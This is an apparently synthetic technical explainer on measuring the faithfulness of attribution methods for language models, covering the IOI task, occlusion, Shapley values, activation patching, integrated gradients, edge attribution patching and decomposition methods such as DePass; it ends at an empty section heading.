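# Measuring the faithfulness of input and component attribution in language models

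## Attribution scores and what it means for them to be faithful

A language model reads text and predicts what comes next. An attribution method takes one such prediction and gives each possible cause an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by whether they score pieces of the input, internal parts of the model, or examples in the training data. The direct way to check a training example's score is to retrain the model without that example. Scores for inputs and internal parts concern a single run of a finished model, so a researcher can check them by changing the input or part and running the model again.

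Attribution scores are faithful to the degree that they match what drove the model's output. Checking them matters because an attribution method returns scores whether or not they are faithful.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream: one running vector per token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. No layer replaces the stream. At the top of the model it is therefore a plain sum:

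$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{attention output} + \text{MLP output})$$

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones, takes a vector from each, and writes the weighted mix into the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single activation from the stream and writes a fixed vector scaled by that activation. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored "unembedding" vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

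GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total and roughly 14,000 MLP neurons per layer.

Since the stream is a sum, multiplying a head's output by the unembedding vector for "Mary" gives the head's direct contribution to that logit. This leaves out the head's indirect effects, which come from changing where later heads attend and what later neurons compute. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that for input tokens the omission is total, because a token's embedding adds nothing directly to the logits at later positions. An early word can affect the end of a sentence only through the layers in between. Those layers are not linear, so the effect of one contribution depends on the others present. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they deal with this dependence.

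### One prompt, two questions

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the prompt that most of this field tests on. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for its popularity: the right answer is a single token, the template varies only in controlled ways, and new results can be compared with earlier findings.

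Input attribution scores tokens by how much they mattered to the output. In this prompt, "Mary" matters, but so does the second "John", because the repetition rules John out. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats Mary's name ("Mary had a good day"). GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Adding a sentence that repeated John's name did not have this effect. Faithful scores for this prompt would therefore have to reflect the role of the repeated name, even though a casual reader might overlook it.

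Component attribution estimates how much each internal part of a model mattered. A component can be an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or an edge, which carries one part's output to another part's input. Edges are scored separately because a head's output may matter a lot to one later head and not at all to another. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output. A subset of components and edges that carries out a task is called a circuit.

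Both questions require a single number to explain. The probability of "Mary" would work, but research on components mostly uses the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specified wrong one, here "John". Anything that raises both logits equally leaves this difference unchanged. The difference averages 3.56 for GPT-2 small on this task, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

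The logit difference compares only two tokens, so it ignores whether the model prefers some other word. This happens often in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods on fixed tasks and models. Llama-3.1 8B's top choice is the right name on only 71% of the benchmark's IOI prompts, and on the rest it is a word other than the two names. When the choice is restricted to the two names, the model scores 100%. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the same two-token comparison to mistakes on realistic benchmarks, scoring whatever pushed the model towards the wrong token it produced and away from a chosen alternative.

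### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, whereas it is plausible if people find it convincing. Researchers had often confused the two, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought was dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

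An explanation that helps people may still be unfaithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would still misrepresent what the model used.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measures how often the tokens that a method ranks highest preserve the model's prediction better than randomly chosen tokens do. In one film review, "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a gradient method picked out "a" and "movie", while attention weights picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The gradient method's choice looks less plausible, and the test agreed, since its tokens preserved the prediction less well than random ones in every trial. This agreement does not generalise to e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs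 in which people marked the words that justify each label. There, the correlation between matching the human marks and passing the test was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models checked. The exact figure should be treated with caution because the test's results depend on how the experimenter removes tokens, but it gives no support to using human agreement as a stand-in for faithfulness.

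Jacovi and Goldberg would rule out human judgment as a stand-in for faithfulness on principle. People cannot tell whether an explanation is right by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human labels have a similar defect, because they record what the model should have used rather than what it did use. If a model gets an answer wrong for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will include that reason and score poorly against the labels.

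They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model did on some inputs. A critic can always find such a case. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 are attempts to measure this on a scale.

### Interventions in place of an answer key

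Without an answer key, nearly every test of faithfulness intervenes on the model. The experimenter changes something that the scores rank as important, reruns the model and watches whether the output moves as much as the scores implied. For input tokens, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the quantity at stake as

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

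where $\ell_y(x)$ is the logit of the output token $y$ on the full input and $\ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$ is the same logit with token $i$ absent. They require two things of faithful scores. One is agreement: the scores must predict the effects of interventions to within some tolerance. The other is validity: the intervention must put the model in a state that its training prepared it for. Gradient scores can fail on agreement, because a gradient measures the response to a tiny nudge and people usually want to know about removal. Perturbation scores can fail on validity, because a model that has never met a blanked-out token may respond in ways that reveal little about the token's normal role.

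By that standard, most tests on ordinary models are imperfect, which suits Madsen and colleagues' argument for training models with masked tokens from the start. The difficulty they describe is still real, because "absent" has no single meaning inside a transformer and a test must put something in place of whatever it removes.

Ablation means replacing a token or activation with another value to remove its information. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on an activation's average value. They used averages over other prompts instead. A third option is to take the value from a counterfactual input, a second prompt that is matched to the first but typically has a different right answer. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one from such a prompt and reruns the model.

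The choice of counterfactual determines what the test measures. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues replace the second "John" with a new name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". The prompt then has no right answer, because neither Mary nor John is ruled out. The swap removes the information that John is the giver but leaves the rest of the sentence in place, so a component that only signals that a name comes next should show little effect. Other counterfactuals in the benchmark keep the original answer and change something else.

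Interventions can also mislead. Scoring tokens or heads separately assumes that they contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but don't endorse. It is often false. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. With this self-repair, a component can contribute a lot in the normal run and still look dispensable under ablation.

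Some methods offer a different sort of assurance, called completeness: the scores add up to the output, or to its change from some baseline. Papers on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the layers by set rules, call the same property conservation. It is a useful bookkeeping check and a weak guarantee. A method that gave the whole logit to the first token and zero to the rest would satisfy it perfectly. Researchers do trade it away: *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* adopts a variant of LRP that relaxes conservation, on the grounds that its scores are more faithful. (Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, namely that a circuit contains every component the model uses for the task.)

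The correct circuit is usually unknown, but researchers can train a small model to implement a circuit they chose in advance and then check whether a method finds it. MIB includes one such model, built for the IOI task.

### The recurring tasks

Three datasets dominate the tests of input attribution, and Jantsch and colleagues prepare them in a fairly typical way.

- Known 1000 consists of 1,000 factual statements for the model to complete, of which they keep those it completes correctly.
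- SQuAD v2.0 pairs a passage with a question about it. They drop the unanswerable questions and any answer longer than two words.
- IMDb holds film reviews for the model to classify as positive or negative. They take 500 of each, between 200 and 500 characters long.

The answer to a SQuAD question usually depends on one short span of text, while the sentiment of a review is spread over many words. An attribution method can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other.

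Tests of component attribution favour tasks with short answers and easily matched counterfactuals. IOI is the most common.

- Greater-Than gives the model a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and counts any two-digit ending above 32 as right.
- Subject-verb agreement checks whether the verb fits its subject in number, as when "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are".
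- Arithmetic, in MIB, means adding or subtracting two numbers of up to two digits.
- MCQA, short for multiple-choice question answering, supplies the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?") and tests only whether the model can pick the matching letter.
- ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, uses the same four-choice format for school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set.

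Studying how a model does a task is only useful if the model can do the task. GPT-2 small answers 6% of MCQA questions and 3% of ARC Easy questions correctly, compared with 92% and 93% for Llama-3.1 8B. So although GPT-2 small is the small model whose circuits researchers have mapped most thoroughly, it can't be used to study the more realistic tasks.

### Three families of methods

Gradient methods score a token or component by how steeply the output changes as its value changes. Perturbation methods ablate the token or component and measure how the output changes. Decomposition methods split the output into additive contributions by treating the model's non-linear steps as fixed or linear.

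Authors classify attribution methods differently. Zhang and colleagues divide them into perturbation, gradient and linear approximation methods, and they concede that LIME, which removes words in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the results, belongs to two of the three groups. Jantsch and colleagues give attention-based methods their own category. MIB uses "attribution methods" only for low-compute approximations to activation patching, and puts methods that learn which edges to prune in a separate class. Attribution patching, the best known of those approximations, could be classed as either a gradient or a perturbation method, because it computes a gradient to estimate the effect of a perturbation.

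## How gradient and perturbation methods compute scores

Perturbation methods have to rerun the model many times. Gradient methods estimate the results of such reruns for every token or component at once, which takes much less compute, but the estimates can be badly wrong.

### Removing tokens

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion, also known as leave-one-out. It removes one token, reruns the model and records how far the output falls. A prompt of $d$ tokens takes $d+1$ runs, one on the full prompt and one for each token removed.

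The output has to be a number. The logit of a one-word answer will do, but people also want to explain summaries and whole paragraphs. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, keep the original response $y$ fixed and compute how probable each altered prompt $x$ makes it, averaged over the response's $\ell$ tokens:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

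For commercial models that return only text, the method has the model write a new response to the altered prompt and measures its similarity to the old one. In two comparisons, rankings based on text alone had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on log probabilities. To reduce the number of model runs on long prompts, the method scores whole sentences first and splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words.

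Two recent methods test tokens one at a time, as occlusion does, but don't delete them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages the response's probability over all the tokens that could fill a position, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. A token's score is the log of the ratio of the response's probability with the actual token to this average. The exact average has one term for every token in the vocabulary, so it takes far more computation than a deletion. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to a token's embedding. It first searches for the largest amount of noise that can be added to each token before the model's prediction changes. It then applies the smallest of those amounts to each token in turn and uses the drop in the prediction's probability as the score.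 The aim is to keep the altered prompts close to inputs that the model can handle normally.

Changing one token at a time has a blind spot, which a function of two inputs is enough to show:

$$y = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and removing an input sets it to the baseline of 0. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if only one input is removed, because the other is sufficient. Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. This is called redundancy, and it can occur when a prompt states the same fact twice.

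LIME can detect redundancy because it removes random sets of tokens together before fitting its linear model. A row of ones and zeros, $z$, records which tokens each altered prompt still contains. The scores are the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z^{(i)})\left(w^\top z^{(i)} - S(x^{(i)})\right)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

where $\pi$ sets how much each altered prompt counts and $R$ is a penalty that keeps the weights from overfitting. By default LIME uses thousands of runs, however short the prompt is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get by with five or ten for each word, phrase or sentence they score. They also cap the number of units missing at the same time, so that the altered prompts stay near the original.

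Because of the cap, LIME's scores depend on which sets of inputs it happens to remove, as the two-input function shows. A linear fit with a constant term gives each input a score of 0.5 if it weights all four combinations of present and absent inputs equally. If the sample never leaves out both inputs at once, every output in it is 1, and the same fit gives each input 0.

Shapley values settle this by using every set. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt one by one, in some order, and noting how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

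$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens, $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$. In the example, $x_1$ adds 1 to the output if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.5, and so does $x_2$. The two scores add up to 1, the whole change from the baseline, so they are complete.

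Calculating Shapley values exactly for $d$ tokens requires the output for every subset, or $2^d$ runs, which is more than a million for 20 tokens. In practice, people estimate the values by shuffling the tokens, adding them back in that order, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging over many shuffles. Each shuffle takes about $d$ runs. KernelSHAP, the version in common use, is closer to LIME. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it fits a weighted linear regression whose solution equals the exact Shapley values in expectation. Another shortcut, L-SHAP, varies only the tokens near the one it is scoring.

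The formula doesn't specify what $v(S)$ means, since a model can't run on a prompt with missing features. Sarpong and Commey compare two common definitions. One replaces each missing feature with a reference value, regardless of the rest of the input. The other averages over values that are likely given the features still present. The definitions agree only if the features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not. Two people can therefore compute correct Shapley values for the same prompt and get different numbers.

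### Patching components

Activation patching does for components what occlusion does for tokens. One run on the counterfactual prompt supplies all the replacement activations, and a component's score is the fall in the chosen metric $M$, usually the logit difference:

$$M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{original run with the component patched})$$

For an edge from head $u$ to a later head $v$, the replacement is narrower. Only $v$ receives the counterfactual version of $u$'s output, and every other part that reads from $u$ gets the original.

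Patching each component takes one more forward pass, which is a run of the model from input to output. Scoring every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on one prompt is therefore easy. But the model, which is tiny by current standards, also has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). That paper uses 1,000 IOI sentences, and patching every edge on every sentence would take more than 32 million runs.

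Activation patching measures the effect of each intervention exactly, but it has the same blind spot as occlusion. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example are the outputs of two heads, patching either one alone has no effect. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups behave much like this. Reversing the experiment doesn't solve the problem. Starting from the counterfactual run and restoring one head at a time would give each head a score of 1, for a total of 2, when the output only changes by 1. With two inputs, the Shapley value is simply the average of these two answers. (Some methods avoid one-at-a-time scoring by learning a mask over all the edges together.)

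### Gradients and saturation

One forward pass and one backward pass compute the gradient of the output with respect to every embedding and activation in the model. Scoring more of them therefore doesn't take more compute, except that longer prompts take longer to run.

The plainest gradient method uses the gradient itself, $\nabla f(x)$, as the score. For text this is awkward, because a token's embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and its gradient is another vector of the same length. Input times gradient turns the pair into one number by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A more general version measures the embedding from a baseline. Hanna and colleagues write the score of token $t$ as

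$$(z_t - z'_t)^\top \nabla_{t} M(s)$$

where $z_t$ is the token's embedding in the actual input $s$ and $z'_t$ is its embedding in the baseline. A baseline of all zeros gives ordinary input times gradient. The formula is a straight-line forecast: it takes the slope at the actual input and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the baseline.

The slope at the actual input often doesn't show how the output would respond to a large change. In the two-input example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, and the output doesn't change until the sum falls below 1. The slope is therefore 0, and both gradient methods score both inputs 0. This is saturation, where the output has levelled off and a small change has no effect even though a large one would. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses attribution to decide which parts of a model to edit, describes the same failure inside networks,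 where a fully activated neuron can have a gradient near zero and still be critical to the output.

Occlusion and gradients both give 0 here, but for different reasons. The gradient is 0 because the output is saturated. Occlusion gives 0 because the two inputs are redundant, which is a problem for any method that removes one thing at a time. The function $y = \min(2x, 1)$, again at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, has saturation but no redundancy. Its gradient is still 0, but occlusion correctly finds that removing $x$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, because there is no second input to compensate.

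Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with saturation by measuring the slope along the whole route from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model's input is the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the actual input, and in between it is a blend of the two. In the two-input example, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to each input is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

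IG scores are complete, meaning they sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, for any function that is smooth enough. Each small step along the path changes the output by each input's slope times its movement, summed over the inputs. Adding up these changes gives the full difference, and each input's score is the sum of its own terms across the steps.

In practice, implementations approximate the integral with an average over points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Hanna and colleagues cite the original recommendation of 20 to 300 points. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline, a common choice for language models. They also test Gradient SHAP, which takes gradients at random points between the input and baselines drawn from a distribution.

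A halfway blend of an embedding and a row of zeros doesn't correspond to any token. IG has the validity problem that Madsen and colleagues raised, because it computes most of its gradients at inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Attribution patching

The straight-line forecast works for components too. Attribution patching uses it to estimate what activation patching would find. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual. The estimated fall in the metric is

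$$M(a) - M(a') \approx (a - a')^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which keeps the slope and drops all curvature. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything it needs for every component. The forward passes give $a$ and $a'$, and the backward pass gives the gradients.

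They applied the idea to edges and named the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(a_u - a'_u)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ and $a_v$ is the input to $v$. The residual stream makes this possible. The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so a change in $u$'s output shifts it by the same amount, and all the edges into $v$ can share one gradient. Scoring 32,491 edges then takes 32,491 small multiplications and no further runs of the model.

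EAP sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that this circuit often contains parts with no path from the input or no path to the output. They instead build the circuit backward from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far.

EAP estimates patching effects from the gradient at a single point, so it also has the saturation problem. Syed and colleagues found that its scores agreed only weakly with real patching effects on the task they checked. EAP also fails completely with a popular metric, KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from the original. When nothing is patched, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores 0.

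Hanna and colleagues saw that EAP has essentially the same formula as input times gradient with a baseline, and they borrowed the same remedy. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average over $Z$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

$$(a_u - a'_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial M\bigl(z' + \tfrac{k}{Z}(z - z')\bigr)}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts. The blended inputs have non-zero gradients even when the metric is KL divergence. The method requires $Z$ forward and backward passes, plus the runs that supply the activations.

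Mueller and colleagues call this version EAP-IG-inputs, to distinguish it from EAP-IG-activations, which blends the activations of the components themselves. In the inputs version, the network computes its activations from a blended prompt, and these need not lie on the straight line between $a$ and $a'$. The activations version puts them on that line directly. It has to work through the layers one at a time, because overwriting a later layer would cut off the effect of blending an earlier one. With $L$ layers, this takes roughly $Z \times L$ passes. For GPT-2 small and five steps, that is around 60 passes, compared with about five for the inputs version.

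Five steps is very few for IG, but Hanna and colleagues saw little change in circuit quality when they used any number of steps above two on the three tasks they checked. They suggest two reasons: choosing good edges may not require an accurate integral, and the two prompts in a pair differ by only a word or so, whereas IG in image recognition typically starts from a black image.

At Neel Nanda's suggestion, they also tried a cruder method that skips the blends and averages the gradients on the original and counterfactual prompts. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement. The two-input example shows how the cruder method can work so well. The slope is 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so the average is 0.5, exactly the IG score, whereas five blended steps give 0.4. The method could easily fail on a function that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so its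 success is evidence about how these models behave between such similar prompts.

The table lists the compute each method needs for one prompt and its result on the two-input example, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ can stand for tokens or components in the same layer.

| Method | Passes through the model | Score of each input |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $d+1$ forward | 0 |
| LIME | 5 to 10 forward per unit, or thousands in all | depends on the sets removed |
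| Shapley values | $2^d$ forward if exact, about $d$ per sampled order | 0.5 |
| Activation patching | 2 forward, then 1 per component | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| IG | 20 to 300 forward and backward | 0.5 |
| Attribution patching, EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | about 5 forward and backward | about 0.5 |
| EAP-IG-activations | about 5 forward and backward per layer | about 0.5 |

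### What complete scores can hide

Whether a value in the last column is right depends on what the reader wants to know. A score of 0.5 is a reasonable way to share out credit, but it is misleading as a prediction of what would happen if $x_1$ were missing. Removing $x_1$ would not change the output, so the correct answer to that question is 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem about this kind of mismatch. They consider a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a limited distance from its current value, such as a loan applicant asking whether a higher credit score would help. The user has two hypotheses about the model's behaviour in that neighbourhood and must choose between them from attribution scores.

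Complete attribution methods can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose each model has one feature, $x$, with value 1 and baseline 0. Model A is $y = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls in a straight line that passes through 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs are 1 higher at $x = 1$ than at the baseline, and $x$ is the only feature, so every complete method gives it a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models because it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

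The theorem extends this to any number of features and any pair of local behaviours, under these conditions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value (or, with more notation, take many discrete values), and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
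- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

IG and SHAP, the standard family of Shapley-value methods, are both complete and linear. For any such method, and any rule that picks a hypothesis from the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

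Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both and meets the bound exactly, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof uses the same construction as models A and B. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Changing the function outside the neighbourhood can give the baseline any value, and so produce any score, without altering the local behaviour. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many, because the changed function depends on a single feature and the others contribute nothing.

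This result concerns what IG scores can guarantee, so some scores may still be informative, and a user who knows more about the model, for example that it is close to linear, may be able to do better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to infer which direction to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and IG performed near chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

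None of those networks was a language model, and the theorem may not apply to the usual tests of language models. Those tests typically replace a token or activation with a baseline value. If IG uses the same baseline, the baseline lies inside the region the user is asking about, so the third condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Complete scores can still mislead, as the two-input example shows.

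*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also rejects completeness as too restrictive a requirement. It keeps linearity and builds scores up from very simple functions whose explanation is hard to dispute. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on how faithful and stable a ranking can be when the features are strongly correlated. This result is different from the similarly named theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

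Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then optimise for that directly, which often means querying the model many times. In their example, a user wants to find out whether a model reacts to a 10-pixel watermark. If the output can't change faster than the input does, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a reaction of more than 1% over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Questions about prompts can take far fewer queries. To find out whether an answer depends on a particular sentence, a user can delete the sentence and run the model once more. If another sentence repeats the same fact, a further run with both deleted will show whether the answer depends on having at least one of them.

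## How decomposition methods compute scores

A transformer has only a few kinds of non-linear step. Softmax turns attention scores into attention weights. A normalisation step (LayerNorm, or the simpler RMSNorm) rescales the residual stream by its own size before each block. MLP neurons apply a non-linear activation function to their input. In most current models, the result acts as a gate, multiplying a second number that the neuron computes from the residual stream.

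Decomposition methods run the model on a prompt, record the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates from that run, and treat them as constants. The rest is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The frozen model gives the same output as the real one on this prompt, and because it is linear, the output splits into one contribution per input:

$$\text{logit} = u^\top F_L \cdots F_2 F_1\, x = \sum_i u^\top F_L \cdots F_2 F_1\, x_i$$

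Here $x$ holds all the token embeddings, $x_i$ is the same with every token except $i$ set to zero, $F_l$ is layer $l$ with its non-linear steps frozen, and $u$ is the unembedding vector of the output token. (Some models also add constant bias terms, which take a share of the logit for themselves.)

We can multiply this out from the right, carrying each token's contribution forward through the layers and multiplying it by $u$ at the end, or from the left, carrying $u$ backward and multiplying it by the embeddings at the end. Both orders give the same scores, but the forward order needs a separate pass or set of vectors for every token or component under study, while the backward order needs only one pass for all of them.

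Freezing an activation function means replacing its curve with a straight line from the origin to the point the neuron reached. The line's slope is the neuron's output divided by its input. A gradient uses the slope of the tangent at that point instead, so it fails when the neuron saturates. In the earlier example, $y = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ with both inputs at 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1, so the line's slope is 0.5, while the tangent's is 0. Each input therefore scores 0.5. IG gives the same scores but needs many passes.

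Freezing the attention weights is harder to defend. In the IOI prompt, the second "John" matters largely because it directs the name mover heads' attention to "Mary". A method that freezes attention takes that focus as given and assigns no credit to whatever caused it. Jantsch and colleagues distinguish content pathways, which carry information, from control pathways, which set how much of it gets through. Much of the difference among decomposition methods is in how much credit they give the control pathways.

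### Carrying contributions forward

The simplest forward method, direct logit attribution, scores components by their direct contributions alone. ALTI-Logit traces part of the result back to the tokens. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, the method splits the logit into the direct contributions of all the attention and MLP blocks. It then divides each attention block's contribution among the positions that the block read from, with attention weights and normalisation factors frozen, and follows these pieces down to the input using estimates of how far each token has mixed into each position. The MLP contributions go no further, so the scores satisfy

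$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l R^{\text{MLP}}_l = \text{logit}$$

where $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $R^{\text{MLP}}_l$ is what the MLP block in layer $l$ keeps. If an MLP block recalls a fact at the last position, the block gets the credit and the words that prompted the recall get none of it.

Each point in the network receives a sum of vectors, one per incoming edge, and Information Flow Routes (IFR) scores each edge by how close its vector is to that sum. An edge scores zero if its vector is further from the sum than the zero vector is. The score measures how much of the sum the edge supplied, regardless of which output token the sum makes more likely.

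DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) keeps a separate vector for every input token at every position. It also carries these vectors through the MLP blocks, using the straight-line replacement for the activation function. Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) keeps only two vectors at each point, one for the source under study and one for everything else, so it must repeat the calculation for each new source.

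DePass, short for "decomposed forward pass", follows the same plan as DecompX but handles neurons differently. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, set it out in steps that amount to the following when the sources are input tokens:

1. Split the vector at each position into one part per input token. At the embedding layer, a token's own part holds its whole embedding and the other parts are zero.
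2. At each normalisation step, divide every part by the size of the full vector. The parts still add up to the whole.
3. At each attention head, move the parts between positions using the attention weights from the original run. Add what arrives to the part that belongs to the same source token.
4. At each MLP neuron, work out how strongly each part drives the neuron, and share out the neuron's output accordingly.
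5. After the last layer, multiply each part by the unembedding vector. The results are the token scores, and they add up to the logit.

Step 4 is the unusual one. Let $a_m$ be the product of part $m$ with the neuron's input weights. The part's share of the neuron's output is

$$\alpha_m = \frac{\exp(a_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(a_{m'})}$$

which is a softmax over the parts. The shares add up to 1, so nothing goes missing. But they are always positive, even for a token that pushed against the neuron. If three tokens contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a neuron's input, their shares of its output are 87%, 12% and 2%. Sharing in proportion, as the straight-line replacement does, would give 100%, 33% and −33%.

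The formula also assigns part of the neuron's output to tokens that contributed nothing. If one token contributes 3 and a hundred others contribute 0, the first gets only 17% of the output and the others split the remaining 83%. On long prompts, this could badly blur the difference between tokens that contribute and tokens that don't. Hong and colleagues list faithfulness and completeness together as one advantage of the method because the parts reconstruct the hidden state exactly, but any set of shares that adds up to 1 would do the same.

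DePass is convenient because its parts exist at every layer, so a user can trace an internal state, as well as the output, back to the tokens that produced it. Hong and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect untruthful activations, used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to the probe's signal, and masked them. Llama-2-7B completed 58% of a set of factual prompts correctly with no added text and 10% when the prompt contained misinformation. Masking raised this to 43%, compared with 26% for an existing method that judges each token by the hidden state at its own position. However, the existing method did better than DePass for both Qwen2 models they tried on a second dataset.

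### Passing the score backward

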